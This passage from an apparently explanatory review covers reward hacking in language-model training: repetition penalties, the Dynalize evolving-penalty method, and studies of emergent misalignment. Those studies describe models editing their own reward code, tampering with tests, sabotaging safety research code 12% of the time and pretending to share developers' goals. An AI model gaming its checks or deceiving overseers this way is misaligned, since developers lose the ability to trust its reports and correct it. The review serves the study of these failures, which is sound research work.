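| GSM8K (school problems) | 79.1% | 73.6% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 81.1% | 73.1% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 26.6% | 17.7% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest a smaller weight or longer sequences. Three tokens is a very short sequence for mathematics, where a careful solution repeats expressions from line to line, so the penalty would have discouraged this useful repetition along with the padding.

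The design of the penalty may also have mattered. HAPO subtracted it from the reward for the whole answer, whereas Yeo and colleagues, whose penalty improved accuracy, applied theirs to the repeated tokens themselves. Both projects used a program to check the answers, so HAPO shows that a badly tuned penalty can do harm but doesn't test one with a learned reward.

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) report a case where a similar penalty didn't keep the text readable. They trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model on multiple-choice questions, with no KL penalty and a reward that depended partly on length. When the model started repeating phrases to lengthen its responses, they added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. Even so, around step 526 the model began putting double asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless filler. The repetition score dipped during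 this period, so the penalty did apply to some of this output, and the model recovered with further training.

### Why other exploits remain

A penalty for repetition lowers the scores only of texts that repeat. Suppose a reward model gives 6 points to a good answer, 10 to a loop and 9 to an answer that opens with a stock compliment. A 5-point penalty reduces the loop's score to 5, and the answer with the compliment then scores highest. To put the good answer first, developers would have to find and penalise everything else that the reward model scores above 6. The Clip and Delta fixes for step scores avoided this problem because they removed the incentive to add steps, whatever the steps contained.

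A correction for length also failed to reduce overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Performance rose and then fell as the policy drifted, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found, and the same formula fitted. The correction changed the trade-off between drift and quality, but it may have made the overoptimisation worse.

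Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor and to write short stories, using reward models fitted to people's preferences. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A penalty for repeated phrases within a text would miss both habits, because the words recur across texts and need to appear only once in each.

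Their method, Dynalize, adds new penalties as training goes on. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a second model then checks every answer against the list and subtracts half a point for each penalty that applies. A penalty leaves the list when no answer in a step triggers it. Separate benchmarks measured the quality of the results:

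| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Direct penalties can therefore work on a learned reward if a person or model keeps finding new exploits to penalize. The counselling run needed 20 penalties in 200 steps. Rare exploits soon disappeared, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, so the list of penalties tended to grow. Scores still fell from their peak in both tasks, but by much less than without the penalties.

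Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found, but training on the new reward model alone still led to reward hacking. Penalties for other habits did not hold back the "Okay" openings, which spread under Dynalize just as they had with the reward model alone, until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered them.

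## Does exploiting simple rewards change how a model behaves elsewhere?

A model that overuses full stops or opens its replies with "Okay" is mostly a nuisance. It would be a bigger problem if learning to exploit one reward led the model to cheat on other tasks, or to behave badly where there was nothing to exploit. When narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated situations, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

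If exploiting a toy reward teaches a model only a narrow habit, the model should stay harmless on other tasks. Several groups have tested this, though with exploits that require more understanding than repeating full stops.

### Learning from examples of harmless hacks

The experiment closest to the full-stop exercise is *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues. Their dataset has over a thousand short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The user says how they will judge the answer, and the answer exploits that measure. Many of the measures can be counted, such as the use of certain keywords. In a typical example of this kind of data, the user asks for a thank-you note and says they will score it by counting words like "grateful" and "wonderful", and the answer writes each of them three times in a row.

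That looks like the output of a model rewarded for using a word, but Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models to imitate the answers, without any reward. The models then also exploited measures that were not in their training, and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to roughly one in ten unrelated questions, such as writing about ruling as a dictator. The hacks caused these changes, since training on honest answers to the same requests had no such effect.

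None of the training answers were harmful, so this is good evidence that trivial exploits can have wider effects. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models didn't have to find the exploits themselves. The requests also stated the measure that each answer exploited, whereas GPT-2 is never given a description of the full-stop reward.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) tested whether minor hacks lead to worse ones. After GPT-4.1 learned to imitate hacks that caused minor harm, its rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking required serious harm. Some of the tasks have additive rewards, like the full-stop count. In one, a drone inspecting a warehouse after an overnight fire earns a point for every hot spot in its images, with no upper limit. No hot spots remain, but the drone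 carries a tool that could create some. To exploit this reward, the model has to work out from the prompt how the score is calculated and plan around it. The tasks all have a similar structure, so part of the increase may come from familiarity with the format.

In *Countdown-Code*, a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. When only 1% of the supervised training examples contained hacks, models learned to hack. Reinforcement learning then amplified the behaviour and spread it to other tasks.

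### From flattery to sabotage

Anthropic ran an early test of whether small exploits lead to serious ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious exploits. The first rewarded agreeing with users' political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the final task, used only for testing, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward. It edited its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. A model that hadn't been trained on the series never did so in 100,000 attempts.

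The behaviour transferred only rarely, and only after a series of tasks designed to encourage it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's training that were known to be exploitable, and told the model about possible exploits through its prompt or extra training documents. The reward came from a program that ran tests on the code.

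As the model learned to hack, it also became more misaligned on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' goals. It tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time when given the chance to work on it. The reward was mechanical, like a full-stop count, so this kind of transfer doesn't require a learned judge.

The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means saying in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked almost every time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. When the model was instead told not to hack, it took longer to start but was more misaligned once it did.

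### Attempts to reproduce the result

In the clearest replication, *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt described some ways to cheat. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time, and their misalignment rose at about the same point. Misalignment did not rise in models trained on a version without loopholes, and it rose little, if at all, in models whose prompt called reward hacking "aligned behavior in this case".

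Other attempts have had mixed results. In early 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models from the Olmo and gpt-oss families. Most learned to hack, even with a KL penalty, but misalignment varied widely between models and runs. Much of the misalignment appeared in a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague to expand its role. Jose and Stastny note that the team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

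The best evidence against broad transfer comes from the models that Redwood Research trained to edit tests. They hacked more often on some new coding tasks, and in gpt-oss-120b the grader gap also rose sharply. But misalignment stayed close to zero on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, except on one that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 are capable of broad misalignment, since they develop it when trained to imitate insecure code.

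One possible reason for the difference is that Redwood's models found the exploits themselves. In the experiments that produced misalignment, prompts or documents had described the exploits, which may have led the models to treat using them as cheating. Redwood's team tried to create that association by adding a prompt that called hacking evil. The model soon went back to hacking, and its misalignment scores hardly changed. However, it had learned to hack before the prompt was added, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

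The amount of training may matter too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined over a million answers from models trained on insecure code and found that stopping training early let the models learn the coding task without becoming broadly misaligned.

A model can also come to reason more about its grader without becoming malicious. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an o3 training run in which reasoning about rewards and oversight became more common. The researchers found no sign of a malicious persona on two of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests. Successful hacking was very rare in that run, so the result is little evidence about the effects of hacking.

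### What the output suggests about its writer

The effect of inoculation prompting is hard to explain if transfer depends only on the text a model produces. The model cheats on the same tests and earns the same reward whether or not the prompt permits cheating, but the permission changes what the cheating suggests about the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, attributes transfer to personas, the kinds of character a model can write as. On this account, training on bad behaviour strengthens a persona that would behave badly in other ways too.

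A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a model puts 99% of its weight on an ordinary assistant and 1% on a malicious one, and that training shifts the weight as Bayes' rule would. After $n$ examples of an output,

$$\text{odds of malicious} = \frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{P(\text{output}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{output}\mid\text{ordinary})}\right)^{n}$$

| Output | Chance from the malicious persona | Chance from the ordinary persona | Weight on the malicious persona after two examples |
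|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating when told not to | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Cheating when told it is acceptable | 50% | 45% | 1.2% |
| A page of full stops | One in a billion | One in a billion | 1% |

The malicious persona is much more likely to cheat against instructions, so examples of this quickly shift the weight toward it, while examples of cheating with permission barely do. A page of full stops is equally unlikely from either persona, so it shouldn't shift the weight, however many examples there are. Real training needn't follow Bayes' rule, but the calculation illustrates the idea that an output has wider effects when it suggests an intention.

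Jose and Stastny tested a related idea by teaching a model to associate hacking with a new trait. They trained it on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist ethics, the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. When the model then learned to hack, it gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that hadn't seen the documents. Learning to hack can therefore cause a model to show a trait it associates with hacking, even if the two have no natural connection.

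Removing an association proved harder. In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers. Afterwards, the model spoke well of hacking and defended it in debates. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Only one of the 126 ways to split the nine runs into groups of four and five gives a difference this large.

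They suspect that pretraining had already linked hacking with misbehaviour, and that the documents strengthened the link while changing only the model's statements about it. If so, a model's statements about an exploit are a poor way to predict how the exploit will affect the model.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

Inoculation prompting may also hide some misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models could look harmless on standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembled their training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when the prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings.

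After inoculation, a prompt that looked like the inoculation prompt could serve as the cue, even if it meant the opposite. These experiments used supervised training. The problem was smaller but still present when the model learned from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning.

Cues may also explain why papers disagree about whether later training can repair a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out with a coding cue after training on 10,000 harmless examples. Finding no misalignment on standard questions, as with Redwood's models, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. However, some of the tests on Redwood's models used realistic tasks with tools.

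### Whether full stops could have the same effect

GPT-2 differs from these models in several ways. It is far less capable, and capability seems to matter, since GPT-4.1 hacked more on serious tasks than GPT-4.1-mini did after the same training on minor hacks. GPT-2 also has no assistant persona for training to corrupt. Its training text presumably included stories about cheats, but those stories would not have linked cheating with full stops.

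A habit learned from a reward can still spread to other tasks without becoming more harmful. A model rewarded for mentioning goblins in one personality also mentioned them outside it, and a GPT-2 that had collapsed into writing full stops would probably write them after any prompt.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether training a capable model on pure token repetition makes it misbehave elsewhere. The closest tests used crude but harmless text. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a programmer trained a GPT model on harmless answers full of toilet humour, and the model occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying it wanted to hack into government systems. Similar training without the toilet humour had less effect.

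The meaning of the crude answers may not explain all of the damage. They were also much harder for the model to predict at the start of training, with a loss of about 6 nats, compared with 3 for the control. Learning them therefore required a larger change to the model, which could have contributed. If predictability is what matters, loops should be fairly safe to train on, because they are easy to predict after the first few copies.

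*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* found that models trained on swearing became less polite in general, but mostly in harmless ways typical of someone who swears a lot. This result fits the persona account better. A page of full stops, by contrast, doesn't suggest any particular kind of person.

Testing repetition directly would be difficult, because a collapsed model may not be able to answer the test questions. The blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the insecure-code result. The Qwen coding model used in the attempt suffered mode collapse instead of becoming misaligned. Such a model might score low on misalignment only because it gave no real answers. It could also score too high, since the UK team found that the original automated judges sometimes marked gibberish as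 misaligned.

To test whether intention or strange text leads a model to misbehave elsewhere, researchers could train three copies of a capable chat model to use too many full stops, ending the training while the answers were still readable. The first copy's training prompt would not mention the reward, the second's would forbid gaming the count, and the third's would allow it. If only the intention behind an output matters, the second copy should be the most likely to misbehave elsewhere, even if all three use equally many full stops. If all three misbehaved equally, the strangeness of the text would be a better explanation.

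Another version could use Jose and Stastny's method and first train the model on invented documents that describe malicious AI systems as overusing full stops. If the effect comes from learned associations, rewarding full stops might then be enough to make the model misbehave.
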